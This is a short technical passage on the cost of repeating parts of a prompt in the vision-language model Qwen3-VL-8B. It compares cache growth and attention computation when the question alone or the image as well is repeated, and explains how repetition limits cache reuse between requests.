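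Repeating only the useful part saves the most when that part is short. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average prompt had 2,370 tokens, 2,305 of them from the image. Repeating the question enlarged the cache by 1 percent, whereas repeating the image as well nearly doubled it and took 3.9 times as much attention computation.

Repetition also limits how much computation a provider can reuse between requests. Requests about the same document can share the vectors computed for its first copy, but the second copy comes after the first occurrence of the question, so the model has to recompute that copy's vectors for every new question.
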